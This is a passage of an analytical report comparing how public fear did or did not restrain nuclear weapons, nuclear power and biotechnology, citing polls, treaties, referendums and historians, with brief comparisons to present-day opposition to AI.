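Public fear had its clearest success against nuclear weapons in 1963, when it helped end testing in the atmosphere. It did much less in three other well-known cases. In 1950, public excitement pushed President Truman toward the hydrogen bomb. In the 1980s, about 70% of Americans supported a freeze on nuclear weapons that never became policy, and NATO put new missiles in Europe despite enormous protests. Historians still argue over whether those protests led to the 1987 treaty that removed the missiles.

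### The hydrogen bomb

On September 23, 1949, Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic device. Some American scientists and officials wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. For the next eight weeks, hardly anyone outside the government knew about the proposal.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of the nuclear program, consulted a committee of scientists led by J. Robert Oppenheimer. In late October the committee unanimously recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb, and three of the five commissioners agreed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb*. The scientists warned that it could become a weapon of genocide. They also thought hydrogen bombs would endanger the United States more than the Soviet Union, because so many Americans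 lived in large coastal cities.

The public learned of the debate by accident, as *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold* (Wellerstein, 2021) recounts. On November 1, Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado defended atomic secrecy on a television program. While complaining that scientists were eager to give away the government's biggest secret, he revealed it by describing their work on a "superbomb". The remark attracted little attention until The Washington Post put it on the front page on November 18.

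Truman was furious. When David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, argued against the hydrogen bomb, Truman told him that people were so excited that he had no real alternative but to go ahead, Lilienthal wrote in his diary. On January 31, 1950, Truman announced that work on the bomb would continue, and in early March he secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to The New York Review of Books.

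Wellerstein concludes that the leak probably forced Truman to approve the bomb, since Congress and the public strongly favored it. But Truman may also have used the excitement as an excuse for a decision he would have made anyway. The National Security Council had recommended building the weapon, and days before the announcement he learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime bomb project, had spied for the Soviet Union.

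Earlier publicity might not have helped the bomb's opponents. In December 1945, 69% of Americans said there was no real defense against a surprise atomic attack, according to *Public Attitudes Towards Active Defense* (Graham, 1986), a collection of poll results. In November 1949, 60% expected scientists to develop a defense against the atomic bomb within ten years. The two questions differ, so the results don't prove that fear had faded, but they fit sociologist David Meyer's account that the first wave of concern about nuclear weapons lasted only a few years before fear of the Soviet Union overtook it.

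### Fallout and the 1963 treaty

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. The testers expected a yield of 8 megatons and got 15. Radioactive fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and contributed to the death of one of them. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) includes a declassified military analysis from May 1954, which found that the explosion had contaminated about 5,000 square miles at levels dangerous to human life.

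Fallout also got into food. One of its components, strontium-90, behaves like calcium in the body, so it passes from grass into cows' milk and from milk into children's bones and teeth. JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes that radioactive deposits turned up in wheat and milk in the northern United States in 1959. The AEC denied that testing harmed anyone's health, although its own studies raised doubts about strontium-90. The fear was reasonable, since a 2001 US government study tentatively concluded that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths.

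In April 1957, Gallup found about 63% of Americans in favor of stopping hydrogen bomb tests if every other country did. That year campaigners founded the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, known as SANE. In January 1958, the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition from about 11,000 scientists. But opposing tests did not guarantee votes, as Adlai Stevenson had called for a test ban as the Democratic candidate for president in 1956 and lost the election.

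President Eisenhower wanted to stop testing, but the leaders of the Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon thought tests kept the United States ahead. Much of the pressure on him came from abroad. In 1954 he complained that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". In April 1958 his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned that refusing arms control could lose the country allies such as Japan, Germany and Britain. The Soviet Union had just announced it was halting its tests, which made American testing harder to defend. In August Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviets and the British did the same, and all three began a moratorium that autumn after a last round of tests.

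Scientists and volunteers in St. Louis then produced the campaign's most famous evidence by collecting baby teeth and measuring the strontium-90 in them. Accounts of the survey differ. The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) counts more than 250,000 teeth, and CounterPunch's *The Legacy of the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2013) counts 320,000. Missouri Encyclopedia reports that strontium-90 levels rose thirty-fold after 1951, while CounterPunch reports a fifty-fold rise from 1950 to 1963.

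The accounts also disagree about how much the tooth survey influenced presidents. The Appendix credits it with persuading President Kennedy to sign the test ban treaty, while Alvarez and Mangano (2022) say only that it "played a role" in ratification. Missouri Encyclopedia says it probably contributed to Eisenhower's moratorium as well, but that is unlikely because the survey began collecting teeth in December 1958, after the moratorium had started. The survey could have influenced the treaty, but by then many people had been worrying about fallout for years.

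Fear of fallout did not preserve the moratorium on nuclear testing. The Soviet Union resumed testing on September 1, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. Kennedy resumed underground tests two weeks later and atmospheric tests the following spring. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

Meanwhile, negotiators were trying to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests. Their main problem was detection. In 1958 an international conference of experts had concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests as small as one kiloton, but only 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. American officials therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors to check whether they were earthquakes. In early 1959 the US government announced that underground tests would be even harder to identify than the experts had thought. This was wrong, because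 Air Force analysts had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but secrecy kept the error hidden for years. By 1963 the Americans would accept five or six inspections a year and the Soviets two or three, but the two sides never agreed on a number.

A ban that left out underground tests avoided this problem. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, also called the Partial Test Ban Treaty, on August 5, and the U.S. Senate approved it 80 to 19 on September 24.

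Fear of fallout cannot explain why the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a test ban in 1963 and not earlier. Eisenhower proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, turned it down. The Americans raised a limited treaty again in 1961 and 1962, and he kept rejecting it until the late spring of 1963. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought both countries close to nuclear war, which made them more eager for an agreement. A conciliatory speech by Kennedy in June 1963 also helped. Khrushchev called it the best by any president since Roosevelt.

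Both governments had other reasons to want a treaty. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and he especially wanted to stop China from getting them. Khrushchev was quarreling with China, and the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate it by making it refuse a popular treaty. The Soviets also worried about West Germany getting the bomb.

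Still, the treaty did more to reduce fallout than to address any of these concerns. A new nuclear power could develop weapons by testing underground, so some of Kennedy's advisers doubted that the treaty would slow their spread. The choice of which tests to ban may have depended more on which could be detected than on public opinion, but years of campaigning had built support that made the treaty easier to ratify. Fear of fallout probably explains why politicians valued an atmospheric ban, while the missile crisis and the rivalry with China better explain its timing.

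The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty counts as restraint because it ended atmospheric testing by its three original parties. France and China refused to sign, and France went on to hold 50 atmospheric tests and China 23, the last in 1980. The treaty did not end the arms race, and Burr and Montford argue that it even helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had accepted it only on conditions that protected further testing, and the United States carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before.

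### The freeze campaign

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher, and several peace groups published a proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Campaigners had previously asked only the United States to stop. Forsberg thought most Americans would support stopping if both countries had to.

Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* reports that five polls in 1983 found an average of 72% in favor of a nuclear freeze and 20% against, almost the same as in 1982. Some polls found less support, including a Newsweek poll in March 1982 that found 60% in favor. According to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*, 43% of respondents to that poll had never heard of the freeze campaign. As with AI, many people were judging a proposal they knew little about.

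The freeze campaign was also far better organized than any movement against AI has been. On June 12, 1982, it held a rally in New York that drew nearly a million people by Wittner's estimate, or about 750,000 according to the Arms Control Association's *Freeze!*. That autumn, voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums, and in all but three of the localities that did. About a third of the American electorate could vote on it. The results were only advisory, because states and localities cannot make treaties with the Soviet Union.

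President Reagan opposed the nuclear freeze, which would have halted his military build-up. His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, later described a "huge effort" against the campaign, in which officials were ordered to make at least four public appearances each within 30 days. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped start the movement, but the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee answered that the FBI and CIA had no evidence that the Soviets controlled it. Even so, a poll for Time found that 39% of Americans agreed that foreign Communists had "duped" the movement's leaders.

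Reagan's staff also tried to take over the movement's language. Maar quotes a White House memo from April 1982 advising officials not to ridicule freeze supporters, and another official argued that the administration had to adopt the word "freeze" to win over any of them. In March 1983 Reagan offered his own answer to the fear of nuclear war, a plan to shoot down incoming missiles. It was named the Strategic Defense Initiative, and critics called it "Star Wars". Graham found that as many as 75% supported missile defense in some polls, while majorities opposed it in others, particularly when the question mentioned cost. No more than a quarter followed the debate closely. The plan gave worried voters another option, one that promised protection without an agreement with the Soviets, and Maar argues that it let the White House take momentum away from the freeze campaign.

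The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution on May 4, 1983, by 278 to 149, but only after amendments had weakened it. Later that month the House also voted to release money for the MX, a new long-range missile that the freeze would have stopped. The Senate rejected the freeze. In 1984 the Democrats put it in their platform, and their candidate, Walter Mondale, lost 49 of the 50 states to Reagan. News coverage of the freeze campaign fell sharply after 1983.

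Mondale's defeat shows that a majority of about 70% in favor of the freeze had little influence when few people voted on the issue. Voters could support the freeze and still choose Reagan for his handling of the economy, so the result does not show that they had rejected it.

### Did the freeze campaign change Reagan's policy?

The campaign did not get a freeze, but it may have pushed Reagan to negotiate. The historian Lawrence Wittner, who makes the strongest claim for its influence, points out that Reagan began saying in April 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", shortly after senators introduced a freeze resolution. In the autumn of 1983 Reagan told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that if arms control remained an issue, he might go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons.

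The freeze movement gained some power over policy through Congress, which held up money for the MX missile in December 1982. *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) calls this the first time a modern president lost a vote on a major weapons program. Reagan eventually got 50 of the 200 missiles he wanted. McFarlane said the administration needed a credible arms control policy to win political support for weapons funding. The MX case is the best evidence of restraint because it shows who applied the pressure and which weapons the government did not build.

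Other scholars make more limited claims. Jeffrey Knopf, in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), argues that protest can push a government toward arms talks, for example by raising the electoral cost of refusing or by giving useful ideas to officials who already want to negotiate. Meyer credits campaigns with helping to put "some brakes" on the arms race. *Nuclear Arms Control*, an article published in The New Leader at the time, supports the claim about talks. It reported that antinuclear feeling in Europe had already forced an early start to talks on European missiles in 1981, and predicted that the freeze might do the same for talks on long-range weapons, which began in June 1982.

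Critics answer that the movement was only one influence among several. At an event described in the Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb*, the historian David Patterson said most leaders were fairly pragmatic about nuclear policy anyway. Stan Riveles, a former US arms control negotiator, said he and his colleagues responded to the movement daily but also had wide freedom to act and could shape public opinion themselves.

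A rival explanation gives more credit to Reagan himself. Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), argues that he changed course between October 31, 1983, when a senior official gave a harsh speech about the Soviet Union, and January 16, 1984, when Reagan stressed the two countries' common interests. According to American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination*, she attributes this to his growing fear that confrontation could get out of control and end in nuclear war. But his fear is hard to separate from the public's. In 1983 he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas that drew nearly 100 million viewers, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed".

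The evidence that the freeze movement led Reagan to negotiate is stronger than the evidence that it produced an agreement. He signed no major arms treaty with the Soviet Union until December 1987, more than three years after the movement had lost momentum. By then, the Soviet Union had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

### The European missiles

In December 1979 NATO decided to put American cruise and Pershing II missiles in Western Europe from late 1983, and to negotiate with the Soviet Union in the meantime. The Soviets were already deploying the SS-20, a three-warhead missile that could hit any city in Western Europe. By October 1983 they had about 250 SS-20s aimed at the region.

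Millions of Europeans protested. On October 22, 1983, several hundred thousand people demonstrated in West Germany, some of them forming a human chain about 108 kilometers long between Ulm and Stuttgart. The left-wing newspaper Morning Star reports that membership of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament grew from 4,267 in 1979 to 90,000 in 1984, and that clear majorities in British polls opposed the cruise missiles.

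The governments went ahead anyway. Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives won the British election of June 1983, helped by a split in the opposition. West Germany's conservative coalition had won an election that March, and its members of parliament approved deployment in November. The first missiles arrived there a few days later, and Becker-Schaum, Gassert and colleagues conclude that the peace movement had failed in its short-term aim. The Netherlands was a partial exception. Its government doubted that parliament would approve deployment, so it delayed the decision until 1985.

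Public fear had more effect on what NATO offered the Soviets. In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would not deploy its missiles if the Soviets removed theirs. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* shows that officials disagreed about whether they had designed the offer to fail, but all connected it to antinuclear feeling in Europe. Riveles called it a ploy to win public support for deployment. The offer seemed safe because the Soviets were unlikely to give up existing missiles in return for a promise about missiles that had not yet been built.

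Gorbachev made it hard for the United States to back out of its offer. In February 1987 he stopped insisting that any deal on European missiles also cover "Star Wars". In notes from a Soviet leadership meeting, he describes the change as a response to public opinion around the world. Shultz thought that withdrawing the American offer after years of repeating it would be "political dynamite". In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated the missiles on both sides. Thatcher later admitted that she had supported the zero option in the hope that the Soviets would never accept it.

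Defenders of deployment draw the opposite lesson from the treaty. Griffith (2025), in *Dreams for a Decade*, a review of Stephanie Freeman's book of that name, argues that the American missiles became bargaining chips that Reagan traded for the SS-20s. He also says that Reagan never wavered from the zero option, but in March 1983 Reagan temporarily proposed equal numbers of missiles instead. The bargaining argument is still strong, because if the protesters had stopped deployment in 1983, the Soviets would have had less reason to destroy their own missiles four years later. The peace movement can claim some credit for the zero option, and the governments that deployed the missiles despite the protests can claim some for the Soviets' agreement to it.

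### Why fear of fallout achieved more than the freeze

The main difference was how much each demand required the government to give up. Kennedy could end American fallout by moving tests underground, where the weapons laboratories could continue their work. For Reagan, accepting a freeze would have meant abandoning new missiles and bombers central to his defense policy.

The test ban negotiations support this explanation, because the same leaders faced the same public over two possible treaties. They agreed to ban atmospheric tests, but the comprehensive ban, which would have made it much harder to develop new weapons, failed because of disagreement over inspections. The Joint Chiefs and many weapons scientists also opposed it. Even when concern about fallout was at its height, public fear led to a ban on the tests that caused it but did not stop the arms race.

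Scientists could also measure fallout in milk and teeth, and only an end to atmospheric testing would stop it. The freeze movement was responding to the threat of nuclear war, so Reagan could offer missile defense as another way to prevent one. Nobody could prove before the election that missile defense would not work.

The presidents also differed. Eisenhower and Kennedy both wanted to limit nuclear testing, and public concern helped them against opponents in their own governments, whereas Reagan used his office to defeat the freeze campaign.

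## When did public fear stop nuclear power?

Public fear ended nuclear power in Austria, Italy and Germany, where it blocked or closed plants that were already built. It slowed nuclear power in Sweden, Japan and the United States, and barely affected France's program. In the US, orders for new reactors had collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident, so costs and weak demand caused much of the decline that people often attribute to fear.

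European governments planned large nuclear programs in the early 1970s and built far less. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* reports that in 1973 the European Economic Community expected 160,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 1985, but by 1979 it expected only 71,000. The shortfall alone doesn't show that public fear was the cause, because a company may cancel a planned reactor because of protests, costs or falling demand. Finished plants are a better test of fear, because abandoning one saves no construction costs.

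### Austria and Italy

Austria built one nuclear plant, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, and never switched it on. The conservative People's Party withdrew its support for the plant in 1977, according to the House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*. The governing Social Democrats still backed it, but their youth organization proposed a referendum. On November 5, 1978, 50.47% voted against opening the plant. Zwentendorf's *The Year 1978* gives the totals as 1,606,308 against and 1,576,839 for, so the result would have flipped if 15,000 people had changed sides.

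Party politics probably decided such a close vote. According to the House of Austrian History, Chancellor Bruno Kreisky hinted during the campaign that he might resign if he lost, and members of the People's Party then campaigned harder against the plant. Kolb compares 18 countries in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* and thinks the plant's opponents would very likely have lost if most conservative leaders had not argued for a no vote.

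Kreisky stayed in office, and six months later his party won 51% of the vote, its best result ever. Many Austrians evidently opposed his plant without wanting to remove him. The referendum let them vote on the plant separately, as Ohio's local ballots did with data centers in 2026.

Parliament banned nuclear power that December, and the plant's shareholders agreed to liquidate it in March 1985, according to Zwentendorf's *After the Referendum*. The plant had cost 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion. Some politicians and business groups kept trying to revive it until the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986. In 1999 Austria added the ban to its constitution.

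Italy had working reactors when it voted on three questions about nuclear power on November 8 and 9, 1987, eighteen months after Chernobyl. Voters decided whether to repeal the national government's power to override local objections to a site, payments to towns that accepted a plant, and the state utility's right to take part in nuclear projects abroad. Each repeal won between 72% and 81% of the vote, with turnout of about 65%. Although no question asked whether to close the reactors, politicians treated the result as a verdict on nuclear power itself, and by 1990 Italy had permanently closed all of them.

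Silvio Berlusconi's government later planned to build new nuclear plants in Italy. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The Italian government suspended its plans and tried to make a scheduled referendum unnecessary, but a court allowed the vote to go ahead. On June 12 and 13, about 94% voted against the nuclear program. That share exaggerates the opposition because an Italian referendum is valid only if more than half the electorate takes part, which gives the other side a reason to stay home. Turnout was about 55%, so opponents were still about half of all eligible voters. The ballot also included questions about water privatization and legal privileges for ministers, which probably drew some of them to the polls.

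### Germany after Fukushima

Germany closed reactors that could have run for many more years. A government of Social Democrats and Greens had passed a phase-out law in 2002, but in autumn 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's conservative-led coalition extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. Three days after the Fukushima accident began, she suspended the extension, and the seven oldest reactors had to stop while authorities reviewed their safety.

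On March 27, 2011, German Chancellor Angela Merkel's party lost control of Baden-Württemberg, a state it had governed for nearly six decades, and the Greens then led a state government for the first time. On June 30, the federal parliament voted 513 to 79 to close eight reactors immediately and the other nine by the end of 2022.

Fear and the expectation of losing votes explain the timing of Merkel's 2011 decision to phase out nuclear power better than cost or a change in the reactors' safety. Most of the money had gone into construction, and the plants were cheap to run. The Fukushima accident had not made German reactors more dangerous, although it could reasonably change a judgment about how far to trust safety estimates. Merkel also had a ready alternative, since she could largely return to the schedule of the 2002 law. That fits Kingdon's idea that a policy passes when a crisis occurs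 and a proposal is already prepared.

Public fear led Germany to phase out nuclear power, and the phase-out continued after that fear had faded. After Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, the government let the last three reactors run until April 15, 2023. A poll for the broadcaster ARD that month found that 59% thought closing them was wrong and 34% thought it was right, but the closures went ahead.

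### Sweden's unfinished phase-out

Sweden's Center Party opposed nuclear power, and the issue helped remove the Social Democrats from office in 1976. The new coalition, led by the Center Party, soon approved another plant anyway, according to Resources. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the Social Democrats agreed to a referendum on nuclear power, hoping to keep the issue out of that year's parliamentary election.

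The referendum of March 23, 1980, offered three choices, and none of them was to keep nuclear power permanently. A plan to finish and use up to 12 reactors and then phase them out, with public ownership, got 39.1%. A similar plan without that ownership requirement got 18.9%, and a phase-out within ten years got 38.7%. (Resources puts the winning share at 39.4% of 6.3 million votes, but 6.3 million was the size of the electorate, and about 4.8 million people voted.)

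Parliament then set 2010 as the date for closing the last reactor. Sweden still went from six operating reactors at the time of the referendum on ending nuclear power to twelve by 1985. The government forced two reactors at Barsebäck to close, in 1999 and 2005. In 2010 parliament voted to allow new reactors to replace old ones. Owners closed four more reactors by the end of 2020, mainly because they were losing money, and six remained. The distant deadline let politicians satisfy opponents in 1980 while leaving later governments to deal with the closures.

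### France and Japan

France built its nuclear program almost as planned despite mass protests. In July 1977, between 40,000 and 60,000 people marched on the site of an experimental reactor at Creys-Malville. The march turned into a violent clash with the police, and one protester died. According to Kolb, the movement lost much of its credibility and never fully recovered. Between 1975 and 1981, opponents also sued over more than 14 planned plants, but the courts dismissed or ruled against most of these suits. France had no atomic energy law that set out safety principles, so opponents could usually challenge only procedural irregularities.

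France's Socialists had criticized the country's nuclear program while in opposition. After François Mitterrand won the presidency in 1981, he canceled a planned plant at Plogoff in Brittany, where local resistance was strongest, but continued most of the program. By 1988 nuclear plants produced about 70% of France's electricity.

Japan had much stronger reasons for fear, but its voters still elected a government friendly to nuclear power. After Fukushima, polls found that roughly seven in ten people wanted to reduce or end nuclear power, and the governing Democratic Party promised to aim for zero by the 2030s. On December 16, 2012, the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which had built the industry, won 294 of the 480 seats in the lower house. But it won only about 28% of the party-list vote, barely more than in its heavy defeat three years earlier. Several parties critical of nuclear power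 split the vote against it, and many voters cared more about the economy and punishing the Democrats. A new party that campaigned mainly against nuclear power won nine seats.

Opponents still restricted Japan's nuclear industry in other ways. Operators needed approval from a new regulator under stricter rules and, by custom, the consent of the local town and the prefecture. In March 2016 a court barred the operator of the Takahama plant from running two recently restarted reactors, and the one still in operation had to shut down. A higher court lifted the order a year later. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and only 15 had restarted by early 2026. Public fear therefore had more effect than the election result suggests, because regulators, courts and local governments could still keep reactors shut after opponents of nuclear power lost at the polls.

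### Fear, cost and delay in the United States

American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, four in 1975 and two in 1978. They ordered no more for three decades, and eventually canceled every reactor ordered after 1973. Orders collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident on March 28, 1979, so the accident cannot have caused the collapse.

Slower growth in electricity demand explains much of the collapse. Demand had been growing by about 7% a year, which doubles it in about ten years. After the 1973 oil crisis, growth slowed to about 3%, which doubles demand in about 23 years. Utilities no longer needed many of the plants they had ordered, and high inflation and interest rates made those plants more expensive.

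Voters at the time were also less hostile to nuclear power than the protests suggest. In 1976 seven states voted on initiatives to restrict it, and all seven rejected them. *The origins of the protest movement against nuclear power* reverses the usual account, arguing that financial and energy markets threatened the industry first, and that the political effort to defend it then provoked the protest movement, notably at Seabrook in New Hampshire.

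However, Kolb criticizes the claim that utilities canceled plants mainly for economic reasons, arguing that political opposition helped create the economic problems. Lawsuits and protests led regulators to set stricter requirements, which by one estimate he cites doubled the materials, equipment and labor needed per unit of capacity and tripled the engineering work. Another estimate is that, without court-ordered delays and changes in safety requirements, electricity from new German plants would have cost 6.1 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour instead of 14.7. Some of the safety changes would surely have come without protest, as engineers learned from accidents and faults. Construction costs also rose in France, where opponents had little influence.

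The harm to nuclear power came from delay, because utilities borrow heavily before they can sell any electricity. Suppose a utility has spent $1 billion on a finished plant and pays 10% interest. Waiting three years for a license adds about $330 million in interest (1.1³ = 1.331). Demand may meanwhile fall short of the forecast, which gives the utility another reason to abandon the plant.

The American licensing process gave opponents several chances to delay a nuclear plant. A utility needed one permit to build a plant and a separate license to operate it, and opponents could demand hearings at both stages. After Three Mile Island, federal regulators also required evacuation plans for people within about ten miles of a plant, which gave states and counties new influence. In 1983 Suffolk County, New York, concluded that people could not safely evacuate the area around the Shoreham plant on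 Long Island, and refused to take part in planning. The plant never entered commercial operation, and its owner, which had spent more than $5 billion on it, eventually agreed to sell it to the state for one dollar.

Massachusetts tried the same tactic against Seabrook, just across its border. Regulators changed their rules so they could approve a utility's own evacuation plan. One reactor opened in 1990, but by then the owners had canceled the other and the main owner had gone bankrupt.

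Utilities still finished most of the reactors that were close to completion when the accident happened, and the country generated about three times as much nuclear electricity in 2000 as in 1980. Fear's main effects were probably to make unfinished plants slower and more expensive to build, and to discourage utilities from ordering new ones when demand recovered. Nobody can measure the second effect precisely, because cheap coal and gas also discouraged new orders.

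### Do political institutions explain the differences?

Herbert Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) is the best-known attempt to explain why similar anti-nuclear movements had different results. It compares how open the political systems of France, West Germany, Sweden and the United States were to new demands, for example through parties, legislatures and consultation, and how capable each state was of carrying out its policies. Openness affects whether critics get a hearing and whether they work inside the system or confront it. State capacity affects whether a government can push a program through despite their opposition.

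| | State can carry out its policies | State has difficulty carrying out its policies |
|---|---|---|
| Open to new demands | Sweden: critics work through parties, and policy adjusts | United States: critics win hearings and cause delay, but little new policy |
| Closed to new demands | France: critics confront the state and win little | West Germany: critics confront the state, and the result is stalemate |

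The theory explains the 1970s well. French and German opponents both sued and occupied sites, but Germany had stronger courts, state governments with their own powers and a law that let judges consider safety. *Political Frames and Legal Activity* finds considerable litigation in both countries and the United States, so the number of lawsuits can't explain why the results differed. Kitschelt also warned against overrating the courts, because when he wrote, no American or German appeals court had permanently revoked a nuclear license. German judges later invalidated the permit for one reactor, at Mülheim-Kärlich, after it had run only briefly.

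One weakness of the theory is that scholars classify the same country differently. Kriesi, in *The Political Opportunity Structure of New Social Movements*, treats Germany as fairly open because of its federal system and strong courts. He also combines the two scales into one, arguing that features that give outsiders access, such as federalism and referendums, make it harder for a government to impose its decisions. If researchers can reasonably move Germany from "closed" to "open", the theory is hard to refute.

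Kolb tested the idea on 18 wealthy democracies before Chernobyl. For each he estimated the share of intended reactors that opponents prevented or shut down, so a country that intended 20 reactors and lost 8 to opposition would score 40%. Openness had no significant association with this score across all 18 countries, but it did when he removed Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, where opponents only had to stop a program from starting. A split among political parties had the strongest association with or without those four countries. The sample is small, and Kolb had to judge how many reactors protest had prevented, which is the question in dispute when people argue over whether cost or fear stopped nuclear power.

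The later cases also suggest that divisions among politicians matter more than institutions in ending a program. Austria had a rather closed system by Kolb's measure, yet it gave up a finished plant after its main opposition party turned against it. Germany's institutions were much the same in 2010 and 2011, so they cannot explain why Merkel reversed herself within months. Institutions do help explain why opponents in the US and Germany could delay construction for years. They also explain part of the delay in restarting Japan's reactors after 2011, because local consent and courts limited a national government that wanted the restarts.

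Resources suggests another explanation, that governments with a national reactor industry find it harder to give up nuclear power. That fits France and Austria. Germany gave it up despite having such an industry, but by 2011 the country had not started up a new reactor in more than 20 years, so it had less of an industry to protect.

### Did fear shape policy, or policy shape fear?

Public opinion before Chernobyl is a poor predictor of how much of their planned nuclear power countries built. *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, by Koopmans and Duyvendak, compared eight countries' plans with what they built, and with how far opponents of nuclear power outnumbered supporters.

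| Country | Nuclear share of electricity planned in 1974 | Share achieved in 1988 | Opponents' lead in 1978 (points) | Opponents' lead in 1987 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 68% | 70% | 2 | −3 |
| Belgium | 50% | 66% | 12 | 6 |
| Switzerland | 44% | 37% | −2 | 10 |
| West Germany | 47% | 34% | 11 | 19 |
| United Kingdom | 43% | 19% | −32 | 1 |
| Netherlands | 43% | 5% | 26 | 27 |
| Italy | 43% | 0% | −24 | 46 |
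| Denmark | 23% | 0% | −3 | 49 |

(The Swiss figures on opinion come from referendums in 1979 and 1990.)

In 1978, supporters of nuclear power outnumbered opponents in Italy and Denmark, which both ended up without it. Opponents were slightly ahead in France, which built more than it had planned. Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that public opinion mostly followed from whether opponents succeeded. Where they blocked reactors, people took this as a sign that nuclear power was a problem, and where the program went ahead, people came to accept it.

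Polls in France after Three Mile Island fit this account. More than 75% thought that a similar accident could happen there and that the authorities would not tell them the truth about it, yet 45% wanted to continue the program and 37% did not. People may have resigned themselves to a policy they couldn't change.

But the Chernobyl accident happened between the two readings, so it surely caused part of the increase in opposition. Italians also turned against nuclear power before their government formally abandoned it, although construction had already fallen far behind. The 1974 plans are an unreliable baseline, because several countries raised their targets after the oil crisis, and Kolb found that later forecasts gave very different results. Britain is another problem, since its protest movement was weak and its program shrank mainly because of failures within the industry.

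The response to Chernobyl depended heavily on each country's domestic politics. In Kehl, on the German side of the Rhine, the authorities forbade children to play on the grass. Across the bridge, near Strasbourg, French officials declared lettuces much like those in Kehl harmless. Protest surged only in Germany, where a campaign against a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel had drawn 80,000 people less than a month before the accident. The Dutch government, facing an election, quickly postponed a decision on new reactors, and few people protested there. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy* also concludes that, across Western Europe, neither critical public opinion nor large protests are enough to change policy.

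### Reversals up to 2026

Opposition to nuclear power has weakened in many of these countries. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made imported gas expensive and risky, governments want electricity without carbon emissions, and fewer voters remember the accidents. In the United States, Gallup found that support rose from 44% in 2016 to 61% in 2025. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island closed for economic reasons in 2019. Its owner is preparing to restart it under a contract with Microsoft, which needs power for its data centers.

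In February 2023 an Asahi Shimbun poll found that 51% of Japanese people favored restarting reactors and 42% were against, the first majority in favor since Fukushima. In January 2026 a reactor restarted at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a plant that belongs to the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in May 2025. Sweden removed its limit on the number of reactors and passed a law to subsidize new ones. Italy's government approved a draft law in 2025 that would allow new reactors. The Swiss government has proposed lifting a ban on new plants that voters approved in 2017.

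Changing a law is easier than bringing back a plant. German operators have been dismantling their reactors, so even a government that regretted the phase-out would have to spend heavily to undo it. Referendum rules can also now block a restart that most of those who vote support. Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025, and that August 74% of referendum voters supported restarting it if it proved safe. The proposal failed because its 4.3 million votes fell short of the 5 million, a quarter of the electorate, that the law required.

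## When did public fear restrain biotechnology?

Public fear restrained biotechnology most in European farming. The EU approved no new genetically modified crops for more than five years, and European farmers still grow very few. In American laboratories, fear led to a short pause in gene splicing and then several years of strict rules, but Congress passed no law. Human cloning has stayed off limits almost everywhere, but hardly anyone wanted it anyway. Expert disputes and the politics of Covid-19 explain the American limits on dangerous virus research better than public fear does.

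| Case | Measure | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, United States | Scientists' pause, 1974–75; federal guidelines from 1976 | Delayed, then regulated |
| Recombinant DNA, Cambridge, Massachusetts | Moratorium, 1976–77; city ordinance from 1977 | Delayed; some experiments moved, one set to Britain |
| GM crops, EU | No approvals, October 1998 to May 2004 | Imports delayed; cultivation mostly prevented; some research moved to the US |
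| GM crops, Switzerland | Moratorium on cultivation from 2005 | Commercial growing stopped; research allowed |
| Human cloning, United States | Bar on federal funds; state bans; no federal ban | Embryo research limited; no known attempt to produce a child succeeded |
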